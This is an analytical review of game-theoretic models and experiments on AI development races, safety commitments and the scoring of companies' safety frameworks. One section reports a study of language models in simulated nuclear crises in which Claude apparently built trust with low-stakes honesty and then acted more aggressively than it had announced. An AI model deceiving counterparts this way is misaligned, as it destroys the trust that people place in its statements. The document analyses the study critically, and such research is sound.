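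Extra teams and enmity between teams can both increase the danger. Enmity runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. More surprisingly, the danger can grow when teams learn how capable their rivals are.

### Learning how close the race is

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 0.9, and the leader has a capability of 0.95. If each team knows only its own capability and considers all possible levels of its rival's capability equally likely, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which results in a 50% risk of disaster.

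If both capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. Against a rival with a capability of 0.90, it cuts its safety to about 0.06 and the risk rises to 94%. Against a rival at 0.05, it can take every precaution and still win, so the risk disappears. Disclosure makes this race more dangerous if the rival's capability is above 0.50 and safer if it is below.

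The formulas behind these figures come from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), which treats the original model as an extreme case of its own. In the original, even the smallest performance advantage guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager object that luck and the choice of research approach also matter in a real race. Their model has a decisiveness parameter, *m*, which determines how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20.

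Public knowledge of capabilities can make disaster more or less likely, depending on *m*. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, it makes disaster more likely if *m* is above about 6 and less likely if *m* is below that.

Cutting corners brings less advantage in a less decisive race, so teams take more care. When capabilities are public, teams that see they are far apart quickly become careful, and only close competitors keep taking large risks. When capabilities are private, no team can be sure its rival can't win, so all of them remain tempted to take risks. Emery and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where uncertainty about Germany's progress towards a nuclear bomb helped lead the Americans to put development ahead of safety.

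How likely the leader is to win an AI race depends on where progress comes from. If most of it comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, the developer with the most computing power has a fairly secure lead. If nobody knows which algorithm will work, a developer that is behind may find it first.

A system card with capability results moves rivals slightly from private towards public knowledge. The leading American companies already know that they are rarely more than a few months apart, so more test scores probably tell them little about how close the race is. The scores could matter more to a developer that thought it was level with its rivals and discovers it is a year behind.

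Emery and colleagues assume that the information is accurate and that nobody chooses whether to release it, so their results do not cover a developer that publishes only its best scores. They also find that risk is lowest when teams do not know any team's capability, including their own. A company that stops publishing still knows what its own models can do, so this finding is not an argument for secrecy.

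### A promise to go slower

A developer can also disclose how fast it intends to develop AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

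Adding firms makes the race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed to outpace the others, which leaves less for safety across the industry. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if someone else caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

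According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer pace, because its competitors should then slow down too. In the hypothetical example below, two firms compete for a prize of 100, which the winner receives only if there is no catastrophe.

| | Firm A's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Firm A's expected payoff | Firm B's expected payoff |
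|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 40% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| A slows, B races | 35% | 38% | 21.7 | 40.3 |
| A slows, B slows a little | 45% | 25% | 33.8 | 41.3 |

Slowing down lowers firm A's chance of winning. Firm A comes out ahead only because firm B also slows, which makes it much more likely that the winner can enjoy the prize. Firm B now has a better chance of winning, and so more to lose from a catastrophe, but it only narrowly prefers to slow down. A slightly smaller safety benefit would reverse its choice. Firm B also gains more than firm A, so each firm would rather the other committed first.

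In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to call for regulation. A rule that slows every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up, so even a firm that cared only about profit might support it. This makes Amodei's request for a law weaker evidence of his concern for safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about what one firm can achieve. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. In the baseline, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cut its capability research to 0.06%, the others would reduce theirs only to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe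 would fall to 57%. If a common rule imposed the same cut on all three, the probability would fall to 6%.

Rivals may even speed up when one laboratory slows down. Their chances of winning rise, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe, which encourages care. But extra speed also improves their odds by more than before, which encourages racing. For small changes in an even race, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that a surviving laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of laboratories. This threshold is zero with two laboratories, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to three times that value with three laboratories and eight times with four. In this model, restraint is more likely to spread when there are few competitors.

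A short delay may only slightly reduce a laboratory's chance of winning. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If Anthropic and two rivals were level and the delay postponed Anthropic's arrival by the full six weeks, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 31%. But Gan chose the value of a head start to make the laboratories in the model race at an assumed speed, so the result is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would lose.

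Whether slowing down benefits a firm can also depend on what firms expect of each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. A firm that gets ahead of safety knowledge exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can keep pace with safety knowledge, and it no longer makes sense for both to race at full speed regardless of the situation. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

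In one example from this intermediate range, the leading firm slows down while its rival catches up. If both then advance no faster than safety work allows, they stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it would not slow down against such a rival. An announcement might help in this situation, even if it is easy to make. Two firms that start level both prefer the safe outcome, so each only needs to expect the other to hold back.

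### Racing faster with better safeguards

A laboratory can promise to do more safety research without promising to go slower. Gan considers a case in which every laboratory must devote a larger share of its computing power to safety but can still choose how much to devote to capability research. In the last column of the table, a common rule also sets the research share at the level that is best for the laboratories as a group.

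| Share spent on safety | Share racing laboratories spend on capability research | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, but the laboratories offset part of the benefit by racing faster. In the last row, they put everything that does not go to safety into capability research, which leaves nothing for customers.

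Laboratories speed up when safety knowledge improves because less danger lies ahead, so another month of delay prevents less harm. Gan calculates how much each month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard for a laboratory to accept it. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could happen. A racing laboratory demands a reduction of about 0.083, while the group would accept 0.0025, which reflects only its impatience to collect the rewards. The racing laboratory demands another 0.005 because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and a further 0.075 because it is competing for the prize.

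In a separate calculation by Gan, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept to their old speed. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

A developer could therefore honestly promise more safety research, keep the promise and still speed up. A rival that expected a slower race would be mistaken, although the overall risk would still fall. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

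These numbers depend on an imagined scenario in which AI development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That duration and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than estimates from data. If the probability is 25% instead, coordination lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

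If the probability of catastrophe from a full-speed race is below about 11.8%, the laboratories do not choose the assumed 50% research share, whatever the value of a head start. Median estimates of the probability of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers are lower, at 5% to 10%. But the survey questions were not specifically about a full-speed race, for which Gan would expect a higher figure.

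The payoffs also leave out revenue from customers during the race, so a laboratory loses none when it moves computing power from serving customers to research. A real company that needed that revenue to pay for its data centres might offset less of the safety gain.

### Warnings that rivals do not trust

Developers also publish evidence that AI is becoming dangerous, and competitors may suspect them of exaggerating to gain an advantage. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

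The laboratories can fall into a trap in which each requires too much evidence before acting because it fears losing its place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. Suppose, for example, that each laboratory would lose 100 in a catastrophe and would spend 5 on a safety project. A laboratory that undertakes the project alone also loses 10 in market position, which its rival gains. One project removes a quarter of the risk, and two remove all of it.

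Both laboratories would benefit from acting together if the risk exceeded 5%. But one acting alone would lose 15 to remove a quarter of the risk, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above 60%. If both had already started, each would continue until the risk fell below 20%. Because of this dependence on the past, called hysteresis, laboratories facing a 40% risk will continue if they have already started and do nothing if they have not, even with identical evidence.

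Under the same payoffs, a laboratory whose warning frightened its rival into acting alone would gain 10 in market position and face less risk, without paying for a project. The rival knows this, so it has reason to discount the warning.

Selective disclosure increases a rival's distrust. Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent tests, each with a 50% chance of an alarming result if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. Its rival initially puts the probability of real danger at 20%. An alarming result from a test chosen at random would raise that estimate to 56%. If the rival knows that the laboratory would disclose an alarming result whenever it had one, the estimate rises only to 28%, because ten tests produce at least one false alarm 65% of the time when the danger is not real. The laboratory would be more persuasive if it let someone else choose the test.

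A laboratory's warning is most credible when its rival can soon check the evidence. The laboratory has little to gain from exaggerating if the rival can run the same tests next month. A rival that is a year behind cannot check, so it has to decide how far to trust a competitor that would benefit from its delay. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattack, a company about to finish a similar model could soon judge the danger for itself, while a Chinese laboratory further behind would have had to wait longer.

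The rivals best able to verify a warning are also the ones most tempted to cut corners in a decisive race. Evidence that convinces a close competitor of a danger may also reveal how small the gap between the two companies is. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* includes a simplified way to score warnings, but the model is theoretical, and how much real companies distrust each other's warnings is still unknown.

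### Finding out in time

Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if each firm can quickly see whether the other is complying. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm's internal progress and when its rival sees it, during which the firm can abandon restraint unnoticed. If safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm, a six-month delay lets a firm that secretly races build a lead equal to three months of racing, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races too.

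If the risk is low, firms race even when disclosure is immediate. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint is possible only if the delay before disclosure is short enough, and if the risk is high enough, restraint is possible with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before releasing a model, for example by letting in outside evaluators. In this model, knowing a rival's capabilities makes restraint easier because it exposes cheating.

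At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei also favoured a joint pause but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These statements committed them to little, since each man could go on developing AI until the others stopped.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models that problem. A firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, both race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Safety commitments could help by raising trust, if a firm that would never stop is less likely to make them.

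At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make an agreement to stop at once collapse. Each firm loses less by waiting, so it prefers to see its rival stop first. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than no improvement.

Gan considers a more extreme kind of openness, in which every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each laboratory bears all the danger that its research adds, so the laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Ordinary capability scores do not have this effect, because rivals can see from them how far behind they are but cannot use them to catch up. Real releases are also less open than this, since laboratories publish late and keep some research private. Gan does not consider that foreign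 rivals can read what the laboratories publish.

### Why the models disagree

The value of being first determines whether public capability information is harmful in Emery and colleagues' model, and it has a large effect in Gan's. If a head start improved a laboratory's odds half as strongly as in the baseline, racing laboratories would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If it improved them twice as strongly, laboratories would spend 95% on capability research, and the probability would be 81%. Someone who expects customers to switch easily to a later, better model therefore has less reason to worry about what rivals learn from a system card.

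The effect of disclosure also depends on whether rivals have time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery and colleagues, have each team choose its safety level once, so no team can respond after seeing a rival cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep adjusting, and openness helps them punish cheating. Repeated adjustment is the more realistic assumption for now, because AI companies release several models a year. But a final sprint towards a decisive capability could leave too little time to respond, making the situation more like a single choice.

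The models also differ on who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can. When Emery and colleagues let the loser cause one too, the risk rises for plausible parameter values, because losers tend to be less careful and each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. A safety promise by the leading developer then covers less of the industry's risk than it seems to.

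In their main comparison, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues spread a fixed pool of resources over more firms and find that extra competitors increase the danger by shifting resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each new laboratory brings its own computing power. If each also adds its own danger, individual laboratories can slow down as competitors enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five. More competitors make the race riskier in both models, but in Gan's a rival could slow down for reasons unrelated to another company's commitment.

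All these results come from working out what a firm with given payoffs would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead studies how people behave when they race an opponent.

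## Experiments with people and simulated crises

In the formal models, players draw the right conclusions from what they see. Experiments can test whether real people do, because researchers assign each player a type and can compare it with what the other player believes. Experiments can also show how hard people race when real money is at stake, though usually in short games and for small sums.

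Some of the most relevant work concerns the security dilemma. When a state builds up its military only to keep itself safe, its neighbours become less safe and have a reason to build up theirs. Two states that don't want to attack each other can end up in an expensive and dangerous competition because neither can be sure what the other wants. Careful AI developers could face the same problem. Each might be willing to slow down alongside another careful company, but neither can tell whether its rival is careful, so both race.

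### How far a cooperative move reassures

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the political scientist Andrew Kydd's argument that two harmless states can always reassure each other, however distrustful they are at first, if they begin by cooperating on a matter of the right importance. It has to matter enough that a hostile state would rather seize an advantage at once than cooperate, but not so much that a harmless state dares not take the risk. Offensive realists, who believe that states have to assume the worst about each other, doubt that such opportunities often exist.

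The experiment took place in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. In each game, the software paired players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. They then chose twice whether to cooperate.

In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, these two amounts were reversed. Anyone who cooperated alone earned nothing, and each player earned 33 cents if neither cooperated. The first round used the same payments multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2.

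These payments show why the size of the first round matters. The table assumes that only one player in three is benign. Benign players cooperate at first and keep cooperating only if their partner also cooperated, while hostile players always defect.

| First-round multiplier | Hostile player's cost of pretending | Hostile player's expected gain later | Benign player's expected loss to hostile partners | Benign player's expected gain with benign partners |
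|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13 cents | 22 cents | 9 cents | 27 cents |
| 0.8 | 27 cents | 22 cents | 18 cents | 31 cents |
| 2 | 67 cents | 22 cents | 44 cents | 44 cents |

At 0.4, a hostile player gains by pretending to be benign, so cooperation reveals little. At 0.8, a hostile player loses more than it gains by pretending, while a benign player still has good reason to cooperate. At 2, a benign player can gain no more than it risks losing.

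The students' behaviour followed this pattern. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the multiplier was 0.2, and nearly 85% when it was 2. Partners trusted a cooperative first move more when the stakes were higher. But fewer benign players cooperated when the stakes were highest, so pairs of benign players cooperated most often at intermediate stakes.

However, reassurance worked much less often than Kydd's theory predicts. Across all levels of initial trust, just over 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round at the best multiplier. Even when two in three players were benign, at most 54% of benign pairs cooperated, although the theory predicts that all of them would. When only one in three was benign, benign pairs failed 60% to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes. Distrust stopped many players from cooperating at all, whereas in the theory they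 only need to start with something smaller.

Excessive suspicion explains part of the shortfall. Benign players defected 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating first would have earned them more, given how others played. For example, Yoder and Haynes put the expected payoff with high initial trust and a multiplier of 0.6 at 91 cents for cooperating first and 65 cents for defecting.

These defectors also learned less when a partner cooperated. Their estimate of the probability that the partner was benign rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Some of them may have disliked risk, but that would not explain why they guessed worse.

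Experienced policymakers might respond more rationally than students and reassure each other more often. But unlike the students, they would not know exactly how many players were benign or have a clear view of every move.

The results suggest that an AI company's first step should involve a moderate sacrifice. Adding a sentence to a policy takes too little sacrifice to reveal much, and even a careful company might be afraid to stop all training on its own. Delaying one product might fall between the two. But the students could communicate only through their moves and had no way to make a promise, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have believed one.

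### What senders convey and what receivers take in

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports an experiment in which senders with high resolve were more likely to take on extra costs, as signalling theory predicts, but receivers did not respond to those costs as predicted. A sender can therefore bear the cost of a signal without getting it across, which Quek calls a sender-receiver gap.

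Such a gap is hard to detect outside a laboratory because a costly signal usually comes with other information. Anthropic's delay, for instance, came with an essay about China and a request for regulation. If a rival then changed its plans, nobody could be sure which part had persuaded it.

Other experiments, including Quek's later ones, are more favourable to costly signals. In *Tying Hands Sinking Costs and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, both tied hands and sunk costs affected how the politicians judged a state's resolve. But the politicians varied considerably in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. Equally experienced officials may likewise disagree about whether a company's published safety framework is credible.

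Most experiments of this kind test threats rather than reassurance. People seem to judge the two by different standards. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public, found that respondents took it as a credible sign of aggression when a foreign state mobilized a small part of its army, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory.

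If officials in Beijing share this bias, Amodei's remark about authoritarian states could outweigh the six-week delay. But a survey of Americans is weak evidence about Chinese officials and no evidence about company executives, who may know their competitors personally.

Public promises require even more knowledge from the receiver, who has to know that the sender would face audience costs for a breach. An official in Beijing may have little idea how Anthropic's employees would react to a broken pledge, and an American company may know as little about the consequences a Chinese developer would face. A promise can therefore strongly constrain the company that made it without reassuring anyone abroad. American companies are probably better at judging one another's promises, because they share many customers and hire from the same pool of researchers.

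### A race in which players see every move

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 of the people they recruited online. Each participant ran a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

In every round, both players chose between a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5 and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player whose company was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

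A winner who had taken only unsafe steps faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance was proportionally lower for winners who had taken fewer unsafe steps. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

The last three columns of the table give a player's expected points in a race of average length (nine rounds), calculated from the rules of the game.

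| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Both always safe | One unsafe step against a safe rival | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe steps.

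The payoffs may partly explain why the level of risk made so little difference. A single unsafe step takes the whole prize from a rival who stays safe, and over nine rounds it creates a risk of only 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. In both groups, it raises expected earnings by roughly 70%. The game resembles the race models in which the smallest advantage guarantees victory, so it probably overstates the temptation to act unsafely in an industry where several companies can sell similar products.

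The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members took unsafe steps somewhat more often. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In an exploratory analysis, not registered in advance, a player's odds of taking an unsafe step were about 1.8 times as high after the rival took one. For a player who would otherwise have taken one half the time, that raises the probability to 65%. In the registered regression, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, which would raise the probability to 57%, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

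The registered regression gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, which may explain part of the gap. Two players who both prefer unsafe steps can look as if they are copying each other, and the baseline corrects for this. It may also remove some real copying, because players who provoke each other into unsafe steps raise their pair's baseline. The true effect could therefore lie between the two estimates.

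The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, a player one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of taking an unsafe step as a player who was level. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's opening move. Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, leaders were estimated to take slightly more risks than followers. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves than that they generally fear falling behind.

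Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the results with a model of four strategies. One always takes safe steps and another always takes unsafe ones. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one opens with a safe step and the other with an unsafe one. When the maximum risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is to open safely and then copy. At 10% and 60%, opening with an unsafe step does better, and two copiers who both open this way keep taking unsafe steps.

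If real developers copied each other like this, the first visible act of restraint would matter a great deal. But the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played, and the model fits best when it includes a lot of random behaviour. The model is a plausible explanation of the data, but its fit does not test that explanation.

Players in this race saw no promises, but after each round they learned what the rival had done, how far it had advanced and how much risk it had built up. A company with that much information would hardly need its rival's safety framework. A promise would probably have persuaded fewer players than a safe step did, because a rival could break it once and win the entire prize.

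The game also leaves out one reason developers have to care about each other's safety. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in most race models a disaster harms everyone. A player's only reason to welcome a rival's caution was therefore that it made the race easier to win.

### Language models that announce and then act

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) separated what players said from what they did, though the players were language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention it announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which had a score of 1,000.

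GPT-5.2 and Claude followed through on their announcements 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Rivals rated GPT-5.2 and Claude highly credible in about half of their assessments, and Gemini in only 21%. They were better at judging an opponent's overall reliability than at recognizing when a generally reliable opponent, such as Claude, would depart from its announcements.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched the announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
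|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne sees a deliberate strategy in these figures. Claude built trust when little was at stake, then went further than it had announced once the crisis became nuclear. Its opponents failed to adapt even though they could see its record.

Some of the pattern may come from how the table sorts the turns. An action near the top of the scale can hardly be milder than what the model announced, and one near the bottom can hardly be more aggressive. Even random mismatches would therefore make the model look more deceptive at high levels. The opponents' failure to adapt is still a useful lesson, because an overall reliability score of 70% or 75% hid the cases that mattered most. A rival that counts how many safety promises a developer has kept could make the same mistake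 if most of those promises were easy to keep.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and showed it, and it lost all four such games against the other models. Payne concludes that opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively. Threats did little better. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and no model ever chose a concession.

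But restraint had very little chance of succeeding under these rules. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Neither state could benefit from a lasting peace. Two companies in an AI race might both be better off if they slowed down, so a credible promise of restraint can help them more than it could help these simulated states.

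Games between copies of the same model suggest how much the rival's own aims matter. When GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides were highly credible, and the crisis lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played itself, credibility was also high, but the two copies reached nuclear use on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Each model played itself only once, so these games are more an illustration than a result. They fit the distinction between believing a rival and being reassured by it, since a player can believe a rival completely and conclude that it is about to attack.

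Deadlines sharply changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, and it won six of its eight games with deadlines. In one of these games, it showed restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it announced. On turn 19, close to defeat, it announced and chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule then turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just noted that GPT-5.2 often didn't follow through and had predicted a conventional attack.

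Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but the model's announcement on that turn matched its choice. Gemini wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would remain as restrained as before, even with almost nothing left to lose. A developer's record of kept promises could similarly mislead competitors if it dated from years when nobody was close to a decisive capability. Patell and Guest raise the same concern about governments whose aims change before their commitments are tested.

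The simulation has a more basic limit as evidence about promises, because models saw a rival's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action it referred to. They could use old announcements to judge a rival's honesty, but they never had to choose a move after reading an announcement and before learning whether it was true. Rivals have to make that kind of choice with most safety commitments.

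Language models also react strongly to how researchers describe a situation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland in about 3,600 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level. This shows that a text about norms can change a model's choices, but the text was part of the researchers' own instructions, so the models had no reason to treat it as possibly deceptive.

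Human experts may behave differently from language models. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Simulations like these are therefore better evidence of what an AI adviser might recommend than of what an executive or minister would do. Newer systems have also replaced the three models since the games.

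### From players to developers

The direction of the human results is more likely to carry over to AI developers than the size of the effects. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory, moves that required a larger sacrifice were more informative than moves that required a smaller one. This finding is consistent with theory and with the judgements of Israeli politicians. There is no similar reason to expect rival companies to reassure each other 40% or 54% of the time.

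Companies would find it easier to reassure each other than the students did. The students met a new, anonymous partner in each game, so they could not build a reputation, as companies can. Companies can also talk before they act, hire analysts to study a rival and agree to outside inspections. And a disaster would hurt their managers more than losing a dollar hurts a student.

These experiments with people matched players in pairs, but a leading developer has to think about several competitors at once, which makes reassurance harder. If a developer needed to reassure three rivals, and each attempt independently succeeded 54% of the time, it would reassure all three only about 16% of the time. A single company that kept racing could then draw the others back in.

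Companies also hide much of what the players could see. People in the race experiment could respond to an unsafe step in the next round, but a company may not learn about a rival's new model until the day of its release, months after the rival decided how much testing to do. A company that discovers a rival's shortcut six months later may respond to a policy the rival has already changed, or may already have cut its own safety work because it suspected the rival was taking shortcuts.

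### An experiment with real documents

None of the experiments described here showed participants a safety framework or a system card. A researcher could test such documents by adding them to a race game. Each participant would run an AI company for several rounds and divide its budget between speed and safety, knowing that a disaster at either company would wipe out the earnings of both. Before the first round, the participant would read a text from the rival company, chosen at random from five versions of similar length.

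| Text from the rival | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| A neutral company profile | How people race without any signal |
| Capability results from a system card | Whether a strong rival makes people hurry |
| A safety framework | Whether a promise alone changes beliefs or spending |
| The same framework with a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals lack comparable ones | Whether an escape route weakens the promise |
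| The same framework with an auditor's report that the company has followed it | How much verification adds |

Participants would then predict how much the rival would spend on safety, be paid for accuracy, and set their own budget. Asking for both would separate people who do not believe the framework from people who believe it and speed up anyway. Using real documents with the company's name removed would isolate the effect of the text, and comparing the results with those from a second set that keeps the name would show how much depends on the company's reputation.

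The rivals should also be people. In an earlier session, other participants could decide whether to publish a framework and whether to keep to it once the race began. The researcher would then know how often careless players publish the same promise as careful ones, which a rival needs to know to apply Bayes' rule. Asking these participants what they expect readers to conclude would also measure the sender-receiver gap directly.

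If participants varied as much as those in the race experiment, such a study would need about 90 people per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in unsafe behaviour between two texts. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 360 people per text, and comparing all five texts with one another would take more.

Finding the right people would be harder. Online volunteers could show whether the documents have any effect, but a company's response depends on engineers, lawyers and executives who read such texts for a living. Researchers can sometimes recruit real decision-makers, as they did for the survey of Israeli parliamentarians. In tabletop games about AI races, such as Intelligence Rising, experienced players could also write their own commitments and argue over whether to trust them, although small groups would make it hard to isolate the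 effect of any one sentence.

The researcher would also have to decide which passages to show volunteers, because someone with ten minutes could read only a fraction of a long system card. A competitor's lawyers could read all of it, including the definitions and exceptions that determine how much the company has promised.

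## What the documents commit their authors to

Researchers who compare safety commitments usually score them. They list criteria, weight them, and grade the relevant passages they find in the companies' published documents. More than one person has to check the grades, because readers often disagree about whether a phrase such as "as appropriate" amounts to a promise.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

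In a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% for a partial answer and 75% for a detailed one. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

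The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
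| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The ranking is less reliable than the general level of the scores. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. If all the criteria had equal weight, OpenAI could close that gap by getting 50% instead of 25% on three of them. Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind, but the order would reverse if treating risks counted twice as much as each of the other groups of criteria. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues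 disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

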